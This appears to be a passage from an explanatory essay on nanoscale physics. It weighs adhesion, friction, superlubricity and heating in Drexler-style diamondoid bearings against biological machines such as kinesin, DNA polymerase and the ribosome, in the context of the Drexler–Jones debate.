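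Adhesion can also close a gap that a designer meant to keep open. The attraction between two faces grows as they approach, so the mounting must be stiff enough that its restoring force grows faster. The minimum stiffness is the area of a face times A/(2πD⁴). For two faces 10 nanometres on a side, this is 5 N/m at a gap of one nanometre and 76 N/m at half a nanometre. The second figure is three times the stiffness of Drexler's arm. Large flat faces must therefore be designed either to touch or to stay well apart.

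These figures are rough because the formula treats diamond as a continuous solid, and because the position of a hydrogen-covered surface is uncertain by about the size of an atom. Doubling the gap to 0.6 nanometres would cut the adhesion energy to a quarter.

Some mechanisms can work despite strong adhesion. A shaft and its sleeve have the same contact area at every angle, so van der Waals forces hold the shaft in place without opposing its rotation. Gear teeth attract each other as they come together and resist separation, but most of the energy gained as they meet is available to help separate them. Adhesion causes more trouble when an arm has to set down and release a large, flat block. A designer could give the gripper a smaller contact area than the block's new site, or peel the block off from one edge.

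### What micromachines show

Engineers have dealt with sticking for decades in micromachines, devices with moving parts a few micrometres thick, usually etched from silicon. In a typical failure during manufacture, the liquid used to rinse the device dries, and its surface tension pulls a thin beam down onto the surface below, where it sticks. Moisture from the air can do the same later. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, Jones wrote that friction and permanent sticking (stiction) cause many devices to fail as they shrink towards the nanoscale.

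Coatings help, but they don't remove the attraction. In *Friction and Wear in Micro and Nanomachines*, de Boer, Corwin and colleagues (2010) studied a tiny actuator that moves along a surface in small steps. Even with a coating one molecule thick, van der Waals forces dominated the adhesion. The contacts also aged, becoming harder to move the longer they rested, though the researchers found that they could suppress this. In the 2017 edition of this handbook chapter, de Boer, Shroff and colleagues still expected reliable machines with touching parts to come from better testing, materials and processing.

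Freitas and Merkle accept in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that sliding bearings and pistons would not work in the micromachines of the time. They blame lithography, the process used to make computer chips, because it produces surfaces that are very rough at the scale of molecules, and nobody knows exactly what is on them. They expect surfaces with every atom in place to slide with little friction or wear.

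This is a good answer about friction, but roughness has the opposite effect on adhesion. Rough surfaces touch only at their highest points. If those points hold the rest of the surfaces 10 nanometres apart, the van der Waals energy between the rest is about a thousandth of what it would be at 0.3 nanometres. Atomically flat diamond faces would therefore stick much more strongly, per unit area, than the surfaces whose sticking already causes trouble in micromachines. However, a sealed diamondoid machine would have no drying liquid or film of water, and its designer could decide exactly where the parts touch. Experience with micromachines strongly supports the need to plan for adhesion between small parts, but it is weak evidence about how easily clean, regular surfaces would slide.

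### How sliding turns into heat

Friction between large objects involves scratching, crushing and dragging debris. Two perfect crystals can slide past each other without any of this, but they still lose some energy. As a shaft turns in its sleeve, its atoms pull on the sleeve's atoms and make them vibrate. The vibrations spread through the structure and become heat. Jones questioned whether the ordinary idea of friction was very useful at this scale. He pointed out that energy is always lost this way when bonds stretch too far to behave as perfect springs.

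An energy barrier can slow a moving part without wasting energy, just as a ball slows going up a smooth hill and speeds up again going down. The diamond rotor that Hogg and colleagues simulated crosses three such barriers in each turn, each about 0.2 kT high. Climbing all three takes about 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules, nearly all of which the rotor can recover on the way down. At 16 billion turns a second, it loses about 1.5 × 10⁻²³ joules per turn to friction, less than a hundredth of the energy needed to climb the barriers. Barriers this low also cannot hold the rotor still. Thermal motion, which makes placing atoms difficult, carries the rotor over them and so helps a bearing like this one start.

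Some published friction values differ widely because researchers confused hills in the energy with friction. In *Mechanism of friction in rotating carbon nanotube bearings*, Cook, Buehler and Spakovszky (2012) collected friction values for one carbon nanotube (a sheet of carbon one atom thick, rolled into a cylinder) moving inside another. The values differed by almost eight orders of magnitude. Some researchers had moved one tube in small steps, calculated the energy at each position, and reported the steepest slope of the energy as friction. That slope is a force, but over a full turn these forces add up to exactly zero, so they cannot account for any energy loss.

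When Cook and colleagues considered only simulations in which the tubes rotated, the range shrank to three orders of magnitude. They traced much of the remaining spread to details such as sudden starts, which twist the tubes, and temperature controls that add artificial drag. Their own four methods agreed within about a factor of ten. In all of them friction rose in proportion to speed, and it also rose with temperature. The lost energy went into many vibrations at once, so suppressing a single frequency would not eliminate the drag.

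When drag is proportional to speed, the drag torque on a shaft is a coefficient times the shaft's angular velocity ω, and the power lost is the coefficient times ω². Hogg and colleagues simulated nested nanotubes at 300 K and found a coefficient of 2.9 × 10⁻³³ kg m²/s, with an uncertainty of about half that value. Results from Cook and colleagues at more than three times the speed imply a coefficient of 3.4 × 10⁻³³ kg m²/s, which supports the assumption that drag is proportional to speed in this range.

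These tubes face each other over about 25 square nanometres, at an average radius of 0.79 nanometres. The coefficient therefore corresponds to a friction force of about 190 newtons per square metre (190 pascals) at a sliding speed of one metre per second. The diamond rotor has no sliding surfaces, and its drag coefficient is 120 times lower than that of the nanotubes, but its flexible axle is a drawback.

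### Did Drexler underestimate drag?

Drexler's bearings rely on a mismatch between surfaces. One of his simplest designs, described in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, has 206 atoms, with a small shaft inside a sleeve 2.2 nanometres across. The shaft's atoms repeat six times around its circumference and the sleeve's repeat fourteen times. Turning the shaft by a sixth or a fourteenth of a turn leaves the energy unchanged, as does any combination of such turns, so the energy repeats every forty-second of a turn. As the shaft turns, some atoms gain energy while others lose it, so the total varies very little.

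Drexler estimated the remaining friction by considering the thermal vibrations that constantly cross a bearing. A vibration that meets a moving surface can bounce off or change direction, which on average slows the surface. Slightly mismatched surfaces also have bands where their atoms line up and press harder on each other. These bands travel faster than the surface and scatter more vibrations. In *Nanosystems*, he added up several such losses and concluded that drag in a well-designed bearing would be small.

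The energy of thermal vibrations gives a rough estimate of the drag on a sliding interface. At 300 K, the vibrations in diamond contain about 1.5 × 10⁸ joules per cubic metre and travel at the speed of sound, about 10,000 metres per second. If the interface scattered all of them, the drag per unit area would be roughly this energy density multiplied by the sliding speed and divided by the speed of sound, or about 15,000 pascals at one metre per second. The simulated nanotubes have about one percent of this drag. Any such estimate depends mostly on how much the interface scatters, which is hard to calculate without simulating the motion of the atoms.

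Jones argued that, where direct comparisons were possible, Drexler's friction figures in *Nanosystems* were "much too low" compared with simulations. He cited a 1992 paper by Judith Harrison and colleagues as an example, but did not give the two figures he was comparing or say which of Drexler's estimates he meant. He agreed that clean diamond should have very low friction by everyday standards, particularly if the two crystals do not line up.

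*Computer Simulations of Friction, Lubrication and Wear*, a review of the field, describes simulations in which Harrison and colleagues slid two hydrogen-covered diamond (111) faces over each other with their atoms aligned in the same pattern. At high loads, hydrogen atoms on opposite faces caught on each other and then slipped past suddenly, releasing energy as vibration. Friction was lower when the faces moved along the grooves between hydrogen atoms instead of across them. Designers of bearings choose mismatched surfaces to avoid this catching, so the simulated surfaces were a poor model of Drexler's bearings.

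Simulated friction also depends on how the program constrains the surfaces. In simulations of hydrogen-covered silicon described in the review, friction fell when the program fixed the load on the surfaces instead of the distance between them, because the atoms could move out of each other's way more easily. Short simulations also need fast sliding, which can produce a lot of heat. In some of the nanotube runs by Cook and colleagues, sliding at more than a kilometre per second caused enough friction to almost double the absolute temperature.

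More recent methods have not removed these differences. *Velocity dependence of kinetic friction by multi-scale Quantum Mechanics/Green's Function molecular dynamics* (2025) describes simulations of diamond (111) faces at 300 K that use quantum calculations for the forces between atoms. The faces carry a full, three-quarter or half covering of hydrogen. Each run lasts only 50 picoseconds, and the load is 5 gigapascals, about eight times the pressure that van der Waals attraction alone would produce. These conditions are useful for studying how diamond wears, but they are very different from those in a lightly loaded bearing.

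Jones may well be right about aligned diamond surfaces, but the 1992 simulation is not a fair test of mismatched bearings. The nanotube simulations are closer to what Drexler proposed. They show low friction but don't establish exactly how low. Tuzun, Noid and Sumpter found in *The dynamics of molecular bearings* that drag in simulated graphite bearings depended on size, temperature and speed, while Cook and colleagues found little effect of length or diameter. Drexler's figure could plausibly be off by a factor of ten or more.

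Such an error would matter less than it seems if drag is proportional to speed, because the power lost is then proportional to the square of the speed. A designer whose bearings had a hundred times the expected drag could return to the expected heat by running them at a tenth of the speed. The machine would then produce less, which is a serious commercial problem but does not show that the bearing cannot work.

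### Superlubricity in the laboratory

Drexler's bearings depend on structural superlubricity, an effect that exists in real materials. It is very low friction between clean solid surfaces whose atomic patterns do not match. Two egg trays lock together when their bumps and hollows line up, but if one tray turns a little, some of its bumps rest on slopes that push it forward while others rest on slopes that push it back. On a rigid crystal surface with millions of atoms, these pushes cancel almost completely.

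*Low-Friction Nanoscale Linear Bearings* (Hall, 2000) discusses an early experiment in which John Cumings and Alex Zettl opened one end of a multi-walled carbon nanotube, pulled out the inner tubes like the sections of a telescope and let them go. Van der Waals attraction drew the inner tubes back in, so adhesion was stronger than friction. Repeated sliding caused no visible wear. The experiment tested lengthwise sliding. For rotation, Cook and colleagues could find only one experimental measurement of friction to compare with all the simulations.

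Freitas and Merkle (2008) cited superlubricity in reply to Jones. In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, they wrote that theory had long predicted easy sliding between mismatched surfaces and that experiments had confirmed it. They claimed only that this could "potentially" reduce friction inside rigid machines. The experiments at the time involved contacts at most a few micrometres across.

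The best result so far used much larger surfaces. In *Observation of robust macroscale structural superlubricity*, Han, Peng and colleagues (2026) made square sliders from single crystals of graphite, up to 0.2 millimetres on a side. They peeled each slider from its crystal with a rubbery stamp, turned it so that its atoms did not line up with those of the graphite below, and set it down. In one sample they measured a twist of about 11 degrees. They then pressed on the slider with a glass ball and moved the graphite back and forth underneath at 10 micrometres per second, apparently at room temperature.

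Friction on a slider 0.1 millimetres wide was only 5 millionths of a newton under a load of half a newton, or about 510 pascals averaged over the slider's area. Graphite on molybdenum disulphide, another layered crystal, had even lower friction, at about 150 pascals. The table compares these measurements with the nanotube simulation and with the maximum friction that Han and colleagues give for graphite whose atoms line up.

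| Surfaces | Evidence | Contact area | Sliding speed | Friction per unit area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested nanotubes, 300 K | Simulation | 25 nm² | 40 m/s | about 7,000 Pa |
| Graphite on graphite, mismatched | Experiment | 0.01 mm² | 10 µm/s | 510 Pa |
| Graphite on molybdenum disulphide | Experiment | 0.01 mm² | 10 µm/s | 150 Pa |
| Graphite on graphite, matched | Theoretical maximum | any | starting from rest | 60,000,000 Pa |

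Han and colleagues report a friction coefficient of about two in a million for the graphite slider, which measures how much friction rises as the load increases. The more familiar coefficient, total friction divided by load, was about ten in a million at the heaviest load and, by their fitted line, would be about four in a thousand at the lightest. Friction hardly depended on load, which makes sense if the surfaces were already in full contact before any load was applied.

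The experiment also contradicted a theoretical limit. A large crystal can bend slightly, so that patches of its atoms slip into line with the atoms below and stick. The standard formula predicts that in graphite this starts to reduce superlubricity once a contact is one or two micrometres across. The largest slider was over a hundred times wider, yet its friction per unit area was still falling with size. Han and colleagues conclude that the models need revision for stiff layered materials.

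These measurements are strong evidence that clean, mismatched surfaces can slide with extremely little friction, but weaker evidence for Drexler's figures, mainly because of speed. If drag in the graphite were proportional to speed and as low as in the simulated nanotubes, it would be about 0.002 pascals at 10 micrometres per second. The measured drag is more than 250,000 times higher. Some other loss must dominate at low speeds in the experiment, and simulations of perfect tubes at tens of metres per second do not capture it.

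### What destroys the effect

Edges are the most likely source of that extra friction. Atoms at the edge of a slider lack neighbours on one side, so they move more freely and can drop into the hollows of the surface below. The missing neighbours also leave part of their pull uncancelled. Han and colleagues found that friction rose only as the 0.39 power of contact area, so a slider with a hundred times the area had about six times the friction, as one would expect if most of the resistance came from the edges and very little from the interior.

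This is a problem for small parts, because most of their contact area is near an edge. Extending the rule from the 0.01-square-millimetre slider down to a contact of 25 square nanometres gives about 90 million pascals, more than the theoretical maximum for matched graphite. The rule must therefore fail somewhere between those sizes, and it can't reliably predict the friction of a molecular bearing. Still, a designer can't assume that the 510-pascal figure for graphite applies at every size. A shaft turning in a closed sleeve avoids part of the problem because, unlike a flat slide or a gear tooth, it has no leading edge.

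Superlubricity disappears when the lattices match. When Han and colleagues rotated their sliders, the sliders locked at some angles so firmly that the glass ball could not move them. The theoretical maximum resistance for a slider 0.1 millimetres wide is 0.6 newtons, over 100,000 times its friction when mismatched. A round bearing can avoid locking because its symmetry keeps the shaft and sleeve mismatched at every angle. A flat part that can twist needs a guide to stop it from turning into a locked position.

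Contamination can keep mismatched surfaces from slipping as they otherwise would, because loose atoms can settle where both surfaces have hollows and act as wedges. The review of friction simulations suggests that such mobile atoms may be a major cause of static friction, the force needed to start an object sliding. In the graphite experiment, the surfaces fitted so closely that little could get between them. In a bearing a few atoms across, a single trapped molecule could jam the shaft, which is one reason the designs need a very clean interior.

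Surface damage causes similar trouble. Steps, missing atoms and boundaries between crystal grains can all catch, so Han and colleagues needed nearly perfect single crystals. Ordinary surfaces touch at small bumps that carry very high pressures. *Directional commensurability stabilizes structural superlubricity in patterned mesoscale interfaces* (2026) reports simulations in which both surfaces were given regular patterns to control this contact. A mismatched pair of patterns gave very low friction, but the local pressure became so high that the coating failed and superlubricity disappeared. The paper describes superlubricity as still largely limited to carefully controlled laboratory conditions.

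Chemical bonds between the surfaces are the most serious danger for diamond. *Development and application of a machine learning potential for diamond surfaces* (2026) describes simulations of diamond sliding on silicon nitride and silica, two hard ceramics. When the surfaces were covered with hydrogen, or with hydrogen and oxygen, friction rose in proportion to the number of bonds between them. Almost no bonds formed at loads up to about one gigapascal. Bare surfaces formed 17 to 25 bonds per square nanometre, and friction rose to 7 to 8 gigapascals before the silicon nitride began to give way, which prevented it from rising further.

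These results support both sides. Van der Waals attraction presses two diamond faces together at about 0.6 gigapascals, just inside the range in which covered surfaces stayed apart, so a bearing could take a modest additional load. But the friction of the bare surfaces was more than ten million times that of Han's graphite. Jones must have meant "free of dirt" when describing the low friction of "clean" diamond, because diamond without its covering of hydrogen sticks severely. The simulations paired diamond with softer materials. Two bare diamond faces could bond even more strongly, because neither would give way as easily.

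A single bond can greatly increase the resistance in a small bearing. At one metre per second, the total friction on the simulated nanotubes is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ newtons. Breaking one strong bond takes several billionths of a newton, roughly a million times as much. A bearing that lost a few hydrogen atoms might therefore go from almost no friction to a complete stop, without any gradual wear beforehand by which the failure could be predicted.

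### How much heat a machine would produce

Jones worried that even low friction could overheat machines packed with moving surfaces, and that the heat would make their parts less stable. A block of machinery might have one bearing the size of the simulated nanotubes in every cube 10 nanometres wide. At one metre per second, each bearing would produce about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts of heat. A cubic centimetre would contain 10¹⁸ bearings and give off about 4,700 watts, more than any ordinary cooling system could remove from that volume.

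A cubic micrometre of the same machinery produces about 5 billionths of a watt of heat. In water it would warm by about a thousandth of a degree, because a small object has a large surface for its volume and heat has only a short distance to travel. Overheating is therefore a problem for large blocks of molecular machinery, such as a desktop factory, but hardly for a single microscopic device with good bearings.

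How much slowing down helps depends on the kind of friction. The second column below is calculated for drag proportional to speed, as in the nanotube simulations, and the third for constant friction of 510 pascals, the value measured for graphite.

| Sliding speed | Heat per cm³, drag proportional to speed | Heat per cm³, constant friction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 4,700 W | 13,000 W |
| 10 cm/s | 47 W | 1,300 W |
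| 1 cm/s | 0.5 W | 130 W |

The two assumptions differ by less than a factor of three at one metre per second, but by a factor of more than 250 at one centimetre per second. Measuring real bearings of this size at several speeds would show which assumption is more accurate, and therefore how much speed a designer has to give up.

Some surfaces also slide much faster than the part they move. In Drexler's arm, a drive shaft 1.5 nanometres thick turns about 700 times to lengthen one segment by half a nanometre. If the arm does this in a microsecond, the shaft's surface moves at 3.3 metres per second, while the segment advances at half a millimetre per second. With drag proportional to speed, each square nanometre of that shaft produces eleven times as much heat as it would at one metre per second. The high gear ratio that protects the arm from thermal noise in its drive therefore also increases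 frictional heating.

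## Biological machines as evidence for soft design

Heat and sticky surfaces make it hard to design rigid machinery a few nanometres across, yet every living cell is full of machines of that size working in warm water. They consist mostly of flexible protein, and many of them need thermal motion to work. Jones concludes that engineers should build the same way. Whether he is right depends partly on what these machines do with heat. One of the best studied is kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells.

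### How kinesin takes a step

Kinesin walks along microtubules, long protein filaments with a binding site every 8 nanometres. Its two heads grip the filament, and flexible strands called neck linkers join them to a long stalk that holds the cargo. Its fuel is ATP (adenosine triphosphate), a small molecule that releases energy when water splits it into ADP and phosphate. *Nonequilibrium Energetics of Molecular Motor Kinesin* (Ariga, Tomishige and Mizuno, 2017) reports that one ATP molecule supplies 8.45 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, or about 20 kT, under conditions like those in a cell.

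*ATPγS substantially defeats the biasing mechanism for kinesin steps* (Karnawat, Toleikis and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. At the start, one head is empty and grips the filament tightly, while the other holds ADP and hangs free, unable to attach. An ATP molecule then binds to the attached head. That head's neck linker folds against it, which steers the free head forwards. Collisions with water molecules knock the free head about until it meets the next binding site, where it attaches and releases its ADP. Meanwhile, the rear head splits its ATP, releases the phosphate and comes off the filament. The heads have swapped roles, and the moving head has travelled 16 nanometres and the cargo 8. With a light load, the cycle takes about ten milliseconds.

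Slowing the random part of this cycle can stop the motor. *Living Cell as a Self-Synchronized Chemical Reactor* reports that when small dissolved molecules made the liquid around the heads about five times as viscous as water, the forward step took about 8.8 milliseconds instead of 1.8. The attached head was likely to lose its ATP by then, and the motor stalled. The standard diffusion formula predicts that a loose sphere the size of a head covers 16 nanometres in about two microseconds, so the head presumably makes many unsuccessful approaches before it binds, or spends time changing shape, both of which depend on thermal motion.

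Kinesin's motion is only partly random, however. In *Forces at the scale of the cell*, Kumar, Inamdar and colleagues (2025) contrast two idealised motors, one in which fuel only biases a random walk and one in which each fuel molecule drives a definite mechanical stroke, such as the swing of the lever arm in the muscle protein myosin. Real motors combine the two, and kinesin follows each stroke of its neck linker with a random search.

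Kinesin is also unreliable by an assembler's standards. *On the use of thermal forces to probe kinesin’s response to force* gives an average run of about a hundred steps before the motor falls off its filament. A cell can tolerate this because it has many motors and its cargo can wait for another.

### Why direction costs fuel

A machine at a single temperature cannot get directed motion from heat alone, however cleverly it is shaped. An example is a wheel with slanted teeth and a spring-loaded catch, or pawl, meant to let the wheel turn only one way. Random collisions with surrounding molecules occasionally push the wheel forward by a tooth. But the pawl is as warm as the wheel, so it also jumps, and while it is up the wheel can slip backwards. These slips exactly cancel the forward turns. A temperature difference would produce net rotation, but heat crosses a few nanometres almost instantly,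 so a motor protein cannot maintain one.

Fuel breaks the tie in another way. For a motor that takes one step per fuel molecule, the ratio of forward steps to exact reversals is

forward/backward = exp((ΔG − Fd)/kT)

where ΔG is the energy the fuel releases, F the opposing force and d the length of a step. With no fuel energy and no load, the ratio is one, whatever the shape of the motor or its track. ATP serves as fuel only because cells keep its concentration far above equilibrium. If ATP and its products reached equilibrium, splitting one more molecule would release nothing, and kinesin would wander back and forth.

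The formula also gives the maximum force. Forward and backward steps balance when Fd equals ΔG, at 10.6 piconewtons (trillionths of a newton) for kinesin, but Ariga and colleagues give a measured stalling force of about 7 piconewtons. Kinesin can therefore do at most about 14 kT of work per step from its 20 kT.

With 20 kT of fuel and no load, a perfectly coupled motor would step backwards once in about 500 million steps. Karnawat and colleagues found that kinesin steps backwards far more often, about once for every 100 forward steps at loads below 2 piconewtons. The first figure covers only exact reversals, which regenerate fuel, but most of kinesin's backward steps are a different process that uses fuel up.

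The same team then replaced ATP with an analogue that has a sulphur atom in place of one oxygen and that kinesin splits much more slowly. At a high concentration of the analogue, the ratio fell from 100:1 to 3:1. The filament and the water temperature were unchanged, so thermal motion alone cannot account for the direction. At a thousandth of that concentration, most of the bias returned. The researchers suggest that at high concentration the motor spends too long in a state where the free head can attach behind as easily as in front. A soft motor therefore needs the right sequence of shapes as well as a supply of energy.

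### How cells copy accurately with flexible parts

Cells also have machines that assemble molecules in a specified order, which is closer to what Drexler's arm would do. The ribosome builds proteins by joining amino acids in the order given by a strand of RNA. DNA polymerases copy DNA by adding nucleotides, the four units of the genetic code, opposite their partners on an existing strand. Both machines rely on diffusion to bring their parts, rather than fetching them from a known place. The parts arrive mostly in the wrong order, and the machine keeps those that fit.

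If the right part binds more strongly than a wrong one by an energy Δ, and both are equally common, then at equilibrium the wrong part occupies the site a fraction exp(−Δ/kT) of the time. An error rate of one in 100 requires a Δ of 4.6 kT, one in 10,000 requires 9.2 kT, and one in a billion requires 20.7 kT. Mismatched nucleotides usually differ from matched ones by only a few kT in binding energy, partly because bonds with water replace some of those lost in a mismatch.

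Enzymes improve on this by also reacting faster with the right part. *Significant contribution of the 3′→5′ exonuclease activity to the high fidelity* reports measurements on a human DNA polymerase with its error correction disabled. The enzyme bound the right nucleotide 10 to 100 times as tightly as a wrong one, a difference of 2.3 to 4.6 kT, and added it 48 to 30,000 times as fast. Together these gave error rates between one in 10,000 and one in ten million, depending on the mismatch. The enzyme works quickly only when its pocket has closed around the shape of a matched pair. The precision comes from a close fit over about a nanometre, so the rest of the protein can flex.

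Proofreading then removes many of the remaining errors. A mismatch slows the polymerase, which gives the end of the new strand time to move to a second site that cuts off the last nucleotide. Later, separate repair proteins find mismatches in the finished DNA. *Fidelity of DNA replication* gives ranges for the first two stages, and *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading* gives round figures for all three in a dividing human cell, which copies 12.8 billion nucleotides.

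| Stage | Errors remaining per nucleotide | Errors per cell division |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the polymerase | 1 in 100,000 | about 130,000 |
| Proofreading | 1 in 10 million | about 1,300 |
| Mismatch repair | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 |

Bacteria do equally well. *Thermodynamic cost, speed, fluctuations, and error reduction of biological copy machines* (2020) puts the error rate of *E. coli* at about 10⁻¹⁰ when all three mechanisms work together. This is a hundred times lower than the 10⁻⁸ that Drexler wanted for a minimal assembler, but far above his long-term target of 10⁻¹⁵.

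The ribosome proofreads each amino acid before bonding it to the growing chain. The amino acid arrives on a carrier molecule called transfer RNA, which pairs with the code. A carrier that pairs badly tends to fall off. If it stays, a helper protein splits a molecule of GTP, a fuel much like ATP, and the carrier has a second chance to fall off before the bond forms. If a wrong carrier is a hundred times as likely as a right one to leave at each stage, the two stages cut errors to one in 10,000.

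The fuel is essential here too, because without it carriers could enter the second stage directly or return from it to the first. The process would then settle to equilibrium, and the error rate would return to the one in 100 that binding energy alone allows. Splitting GTP makes the step practically one-way, so the second check is independent of the first. The cell uses about 20 kT for each rejected carrier, including correct ones that fall off by chance.

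Accuracy therefore trades off against speed and energy use. *Translational Fidelity during Bacterial Stresses and Host Interactions* cites an estimate that protein synthesis uses 70 percent of a cell's ATP, though most of this goes to building the protein and only part to checking. According to *Many Will Enter, Few Will Win* (2025), measured reaction rates put the ribosome near its maximum possible speed, where it makes about ten times as many errors as the minimum it could achieve.

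The ribosome may also make more errors than the usual figure of one in 10,000. Earlier tests typically looked at a single position in a single protein. In *Translation accuracy in E. coli*, Stikeleather, Ali and colleagues (2026) searched all the proteins they could detect and found that about two in every thousand amino acids were wrong. At that rate, 45 percent of proteins with 300 amino acids contain at least one mistake. Some chemical damage looks exactly like a wrong amino acid, so the team excluded seven kinds of substitution, but any damage they missed would inflate the count. Even so, *E. coli* evidently survives with many imperfect proteins.

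These methods would be hard to transfer directly to diamond. Nucleotides have distinctive shapes, but carbon pairs are identical, so only position can determine where each one goes. Proofreading also depends on removing mistakes with little energy, and a misplaced carbon atom in diamond can have several bonds, each well over a hundred kT strong. CBN's tools have, however, picked up stray atoms on silicon with a probe. The general principle still applies, because an arm that can detect and undo its errors does not have to be as stiff.

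### What Jones claims and what he does not

In Physics World, Jones argued that billions of years of evolution have fitted life to the physics of the nanoscale. Brownian motion brings molecules together and changes their shape, and strong surface forces let matching parts stick together.

*Challenges in Soft Nanotechnology* (Jones, 2009) described how designers could use the same effects. The forces that hold soft matter together have energies comparable to kT, so small changes in the surroundings can rearrange it. For example, a layer of acidic polymer chains attached to a surface lies flat in acid. In a less acidic liquid, the chains become charged, repel each other and stretch outwards, so a chemical change produces motion. Self-assembly works because the molecules contain the information for the structure. This makes it cheap to scale up but limits what a designer can specify. For instance,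 some polymers spontaneously form hollow spheres with walls of a predictable thickness, but the spheres vary widely in size.

Jones acknowledged that engineers were far from copying a cell. He thought self-replication was out of reach for any synthetic system at the time, and that complex designs would probably have to come from artificial evolution, because there are too many possible molecules to search by reasoning.

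Engineers can also use the cell's own parts. McEuen (2012), in *Small Machines*, wrote that the rotary motor that drives a bacterium's tail was far beyond anything he and his colleagues could make with chip-making methods. But he also described a commercial DNA sequencer that combines a hard, engineered structure with a soft, natural one. It places a single DNA polymerase in a tiny manufactured well and reads the flashes of light as the enzyme adds nucleotides.

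People on both sides often merge three claims that need different evidence: that soft machines work, that rigid machines cannot work, and that rigid machines are harder to achieve than soft ones. Cells prove the first claim, and Drexler accepts it. Jones asserts the first and third but not the second.

An editor was partly responsible for the confusion. When IEEE Spectrum ran an article by Jones in June 2008, its contents page said that tiny repair robots "violate the laws of physics". The article itself had a different subtitle, and Jones wrote only that "we have no idea" whether complex rigid machinery could survive at this scale. Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* pointed out the discrepancy and quoted a passage from his book in which he says he does not hold the view given on the contents page.

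Jones's doubts are mainly about how to get from soft machines to hard ones. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), notes from an interview about catastrophic risks, he said it was completely unclear how anyone would make that transition, but that he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds. The third claim is well supported for now, since cells supply working soft machines that engineers can study, modify and reuse, while nobody has built even one diamondoid bearing. But better tools could make hard machines easier to reach, which would weaken the claim without any change in the physics.

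### What evolution had a chance to try

The absence of diamond gears from cells tells us almost nothing about whether rigid machines can work, because evolution almost certainly never had the chance to try them. Evolution modifies organisms that already live and reproduce, and each intermediate form has to survive. Cells make their parts in water, from chains of amino acids that fold up. Drexler's tools have tips of bare, reactive carbon that water or oxygen would ruin, so they need a vacuum, and a partly evolved vacuum chamber would not help a bacterium survive.

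Jones anticipated part of this reply. He wrote that judging how well life is adapted would require knowing how many alternative schemes had arisen and failed, and whether some had died out by accident. He would still be very surprised if engineers could do better. His argument is strongest for machines that would have to feed and reproduce in the open, as organisms do, because evolution has tested a vast number of designs for that job. It is much weaker for a machine that makes diamond in a vacuum, which no organism has ever needed to do.

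Natural machines may also be less than optimal. Ariga and colleagues measured kinesin's energy use while it pulled against 2 piconewtons. The work it did and the heat they could detect from its movement made up only about 20 percent of the fuel energy, and they concluded that the other 80 percent is lost inside the motor. Kato, Ariga and Tanogami (2026), in *Energy Conversion, Fluctuation Suppression, and Information Transfer*, compared four measures of kinesin's efficiency in a single model. All four were generally low, including one that earlier researchers had put at 70 to 90 percent but that reached no more than about 30 percent in the model. By contrast, experiments on F₁-ATPase, a rotary protein motor, account for nearly all of its fuel energy.

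Low efficiency does not prove that a design is poor. Kato and colleagues stress that evolution may have optimised kinesin for something else, such as speed. A cell may gain little from saving fuel on transport. DNA copying offers a more direct test, because speed, accuracy and energy use all matter there. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* (2026) starts from a model of a viral DNA polymerase and finds changes to its reaction rates that would make it faster and more accurate while reducing its energy use. If a real protein could have those rates, the natural enzyme would not be optimal on any of the three measures. But the model does not show that such a protein exists, and physical constraints on folding may make one impossible.

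Another reply is that cells already contain stiff, machine-like parts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists struts, bearings, ratchets, cables and motors, and notes that the ribosome performs rudimentary positional assembly when it holds two molecules in place to react. These examples show that something resembling ordinary machinery can work at this scale. But a microtubule is stiff only compared with other protein structures, and protein is hundreds of times less stiff than diamond. All these parts also work in water, so they provide no evidence about how hard, dry surfaces behave.

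The same book gives a better reason for expecting an assembler to look unlike a cell. Most natural machines don't need to move a part to an arbitrary place on command, so there was no selection pressure for a good general-purpose arm. Engineers who want one face the same problem as designers of factory robots. A crystal that stretches by one percent when a voltage is applied, of the kind used in microscopes, would have to be 10 micrometres long to move a tool 100 nanometres, while a jointed arm 200 or 300 nanometres long could move it as far.

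Freitas and Merkle answered Jones's 2008 article in a letter to IEEE Spectrum, which published only one of the responses it received, not theirs. They treated his objections as known research problems. They argued, among other things, that diamondoid motors, unlike biological ones, do not need thermal noise to operate. This holds for a motor like the electrostatic one in *Nanosystems*, which a voltage would turn. CBN's experiments give some support to the broader idea, since mechanical force moved carbon pairs over every barrier at 4 K, a temperature at which kinesin would be frozen.

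However, a motor that does not need thermal noise still has to withstand it, and the rule about direction applies to rigid motors too. To keep backward cycles down to one in 100 million, a motor must release about 18 kT as heat in each cycle, whether its parts are protein or diamond. Stiffness can reduce the wasted motion that makes kinesin fall so far short of the limit, but only if friction is low. The friction results for graphite and nanotubes are encouraging but not conclusive.

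In the letter, Freitas and Merkle also objected to Jones's reference to 15 years of intense research, saying that diamondoid machinery, as opposed to nanotechnology in general, had received none. If so, the lack of working diamondoid devices in 2008 was weak evidence that they were impossible.

### A clean interior with a door

Jones asked what would stop particles from sticking to a tiny robot and clogging its gears. Freitas and Merkle answered that the gears would sit in sealed housings. The housings would keep proteins out, but they create the problem that Jones listed fifth in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. Drexler's machines need what he called a eutactic environment, an interior in which every molecule is controlled. Yet a machine that builds things must take in raw materials and let out products, and in vacuum equipment the connections to the outside cause most of the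 trouble.

*Nanosystems* proposes a rotor with pockets around its rim, set into the wall of the machine. A pocket facing outwards binds one kind of molecule from the surrounding liquid. The rotor then carries the molecule inside, where a cam pushes a rod into the pocket to force the molecule out. Supporters point to cell membranes, which contain pumps that do much the same. Jones replied that those pumps are soft machines that work only because they flex, and that their selectivity is only statistical. A calcium pump distinguishes calcium from sodium fairly well, and a cell can tolerate some mistakes. He considered the rotor a rough sketch and asked for a molecular design of a rigid valve that admits a chosen molecule and excludes water and oxygen with 100 percent efficiency.

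His point about flexing is only partly convincing. A pump must expose its pocket to one side at a time and hold the molecule more tightly on the side where the pump picks it up. Proteins do both by changing shape. A rigid rotor could do the first by turning and the second by moving a rod, so neither job requires a soft material. But a flexible pocket can close around its target and make up for small misfits, whereas a rigid one must be made in the right shape, and an error of 0.1 nanometres could spoil the fit.

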